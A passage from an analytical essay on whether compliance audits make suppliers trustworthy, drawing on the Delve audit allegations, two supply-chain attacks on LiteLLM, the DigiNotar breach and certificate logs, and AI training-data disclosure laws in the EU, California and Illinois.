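A few days before the malicious releases, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's customers accused the firm of faking compliance. *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) alleges that the firm drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them with little or no checking. The post also describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public page listing a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. The writer says the evidence for these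 claims came from Delve's platform and from draft reports that Delve had exposed through a public spreadsheet.

The post's writer says Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and that the lower price included SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test by hired hackers. Even if the entire $6,000 went to the test, that would be $30 an hour, far less than skilled testers normally charge. The writer says the company got only an automated scan.

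Delve denies the accusations. According to TechInformed, it replied that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It later offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. The point about who issues the reports doesn't answer the allegation, because an auditor can issue a report that somebody else drafted. Still, the case against Delve comes from an anonymous author with a grievance, and neither side's account is a finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body. The allegations concern Delve's general methods and don't establish what happened in LiteLLM's audits.

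A sound SOC 2 certificate would not have ruled out the March attack. SOC 2 gives companies considerable choice over their security measures, and auditors often look for evidence that a company scans its software for weaknesses. LiteLLM did scan its software, and the attackers got in through the scanner, Trivy. A good auditor might well have objected to the permanent passwords or the unspecified version of Trivy, since neither is hard to find. But the auditor would have been reporting on past months, and could not have known that Trivy's maintainers had missed a token.

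As with re-running training steps, checking a sample is much more likely to find common faults than rare ones. Suppose a company has to cancel 200 keys in a year, and an auditor checks 25 of them at random. If staff forgot to cancel ten, the auditor has about a 75% chance of finding at least one of those ten. The chance falls to 12.5% if staff forgot only one, and one key may be enough for an attacker.

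### A second attack after a new audit

After the March attack, LiteLLM made many of the changes a critic would have asked for. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would recertify with a competitor of Delve and look for independent auditors. By the end of May it had a new SOC 2 Type 2 report, which LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* describes as validated by an independent auditor, without naming the firm. The company also rebuilt its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it signed its container images (ready-to-run packages of the program), and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release.

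On 21 October attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system for running AI agents.

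The agents needed a GitHub login to propose changes to code, and the company had given them an unrestricted token belonging to an owner of its entire GitHub organisation. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, switch off the protections on the release process and point that process at a different repository. LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule that week so that any two engineers could release fixes. The attacker therefore started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

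| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that should have stopped working | A Trivy token | LiteLLM's own master key |
| How long it stayed usable | About 20 days, by CloudSEK's reconstruction | 136 days between the leak and its use |
| LiteLLM's certificates | Obtained through Delve | A new SOC 2 report, prepared with Vanta |
| Route to PyPI | Uploaded directly, outside the release process | LiteLLM's release process |
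| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The October download figure is an estimate by Wiz, as reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Ankura (2026) found no established link between the two attacks, so they may be unrelated.

The new audit may have been sound. LiteLLM had the report within three days of the leak, so the auditor had almost no chance to notice that the key still worked. The attack came nearly five months later, when a customer who asked for LiteLLM's current certificate would still have received the May report. LiteLLM's experience shows that replacing a doubtful certificate with a respectable one doesn't make a supplier safe to trust without other checks. Audits may still be useful, since nobody knows how many attacks LiteLLM's better controls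 prevented.

A simple automatic check might have caught the October attack on LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes build records for the container image that list the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen. A program that compared the recorded source with the expected one could have rejected the image, unlike in the TanStack attack, where the records listed the correct repository. In the March attack, the attackers uploaded the packages directly, so a check for missing build records could have helped if LiteLLM had already been publishing signed ones.

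### What changed after DigiNotar

DigiNotar, the Dutch web certificate company whose breach led to public certificate logs, had also passed outside audits. In July 2011 an attacker made its systems issue false certificates for well-known websites, including Google's. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it knew of, but didn't warn the public. The fraud became known in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser, which had its own list of the issuers Google used.

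Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted 531 false certificates. It found that someone had used the false Google certificate against roughly 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. It also found that DigiNotar had weak passwords and had not separated its most important servers from the rest, which are the kind of faults an audit should catch. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by the end of September.

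The industry kept its audits and added the logs, which soon exposed improper certificates from a much larger company. In 2015 Google noticed a logged certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. A subsidiary of Symantec had issued it. Symantec's first internal review found 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec eventually counted over 2,600.

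Some of this would carry over to AI audits. Auditors could enter each report in a public log, with the client, the period, the scope and the names of the people who did the work. A customer could then confirm that a certificate exists and see how many others the same people signed that month. If two auditors had signed 200 reports in a week, the customer could conclude that they hadn't done the work properly. deepdelver was able to compare Delve's reports with one another only because a spreadsheet leaked.

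But SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, and a log of their hashes wouldn't show that two reports differ only in the client's name. The log would need to include at least the auditor's tests and conclusions in readable form, with sensitive details removed, and companies may resist publishing even that.

The person who spots the false entry is harder to replace. Google knew which certificates it had requested and had good reason to look for others. The auditor and the client know best whether an audit was careless, but both benefit from keeping quiet. Customers usually know too little about the audit to tell. A dishonest claim about training data is easier to expose, because an author or publisher who sees their own work listed as licensed knows whether they agreed.

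Web browsers can also enforce the rules. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs since 2018, and a website whose certificate doesn't qualify loses most of its visitors. Browser makers can also reject auditors. In 2016 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office after problems at a certificate company that office had audited. AI has no equivalent of the browser, though a few large buyers or cloud companies could fill that role by refusing suppliers whose auditors do poor work. They would face the same pressure as the operators of trust lists, who may hesitate to remove an issuer that many honest companies use.

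### What the law asks for and who checks it

Recent laws require more disclosure about training data than checking of it. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material, among other things. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

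The Commission can therefore act against a missing or inadequate summary. But according to the act's recitals, its AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing the copyright position of each work, so this process doesn't include checking with the photographer.

The summary may be more useful as something like a certificate log, in which a newspaper can look for its own domain and complain if it is listed. This works less well for small websites, which may not appear on the list, or for authors whose work reached the developer inside somebody else's dataset. A developer could also leave out a source, and an outsider would struggle to prove the omission.

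California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data since January 2026. They must name the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes copyrighted material. The law requires no audit and sets no penalty of its own. A developer could comply in good faith by repeating what a data supplier told it, and the supplier's unchecked claim would then appear on the website of a much better-known company.

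AB 1405, also from California, provides for a state register of auditors. A register could make it easier to identify who signed a bad report and to collect complaints in one place. It would not by itself show that an auditor is competent, though a careless reader might take enrolment for approval. Its usefulness depends largely on whether the state investigates complaints and removes auditors from the register.

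Illinois goes further by requiring audits from 2028. Their value for the claims discussed here will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own safety procedures could give a favourable report to a company whose dataset licences are all wrong. To check the licences, the auditor would have to pick some items and contact their owners.

Where a company chooses and pays its own auditor, these laws also do not remove the incentive that the Delve dispute exposed. A company that wants a certificate quickly has little reason to prefer a firm that finds problems. Customers or a regulator could choose the auditor instead, or a second firm could be paid to repeat a random share of audits. Each option would cost more, and the added cost would burden small suppliers most.

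### What would settle the question

Researchers could test auditors directly. With the agreement of a company's directors, they could place a harmless decoy key in a public repository some months before an audit, and list it as exposed without cancelling it. Neither the staff nor the auditor would know it was a test. The researchers would record whether the staff cancelled the key and, if not, whether the auditor noticed. A cheaper version would give ten audit firms the same file of evidence with planted faults, such as minutes of a board meeting on a day when the directors were elsewhere, and compare which faults each firm found.

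A second study would test whether certified suppliers are safer. Testers would run a fixed set of checks, including whether old credentials still work, on certified and uncertified companies of similar size. If 10% of the certified companies failed and 20% of the others did, about 200 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certificates, so the testers should also examine some companies before and after their first audit.

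An auditor could run the rights-holder survey suggested for licence labels on each supplier's training data. If these audits found many false claims by suppliers who already held general security certificates, buyers should insist on this kind of sampling and give the certificates much less weight. If the audit results mostly agreed with the certificates, a certificate would be a reasonable substitute for checking low-risk data. In either case, it would be unsafe to skip the automatic checks on each release, because a supplier can leak a key the same week it passes an audit.
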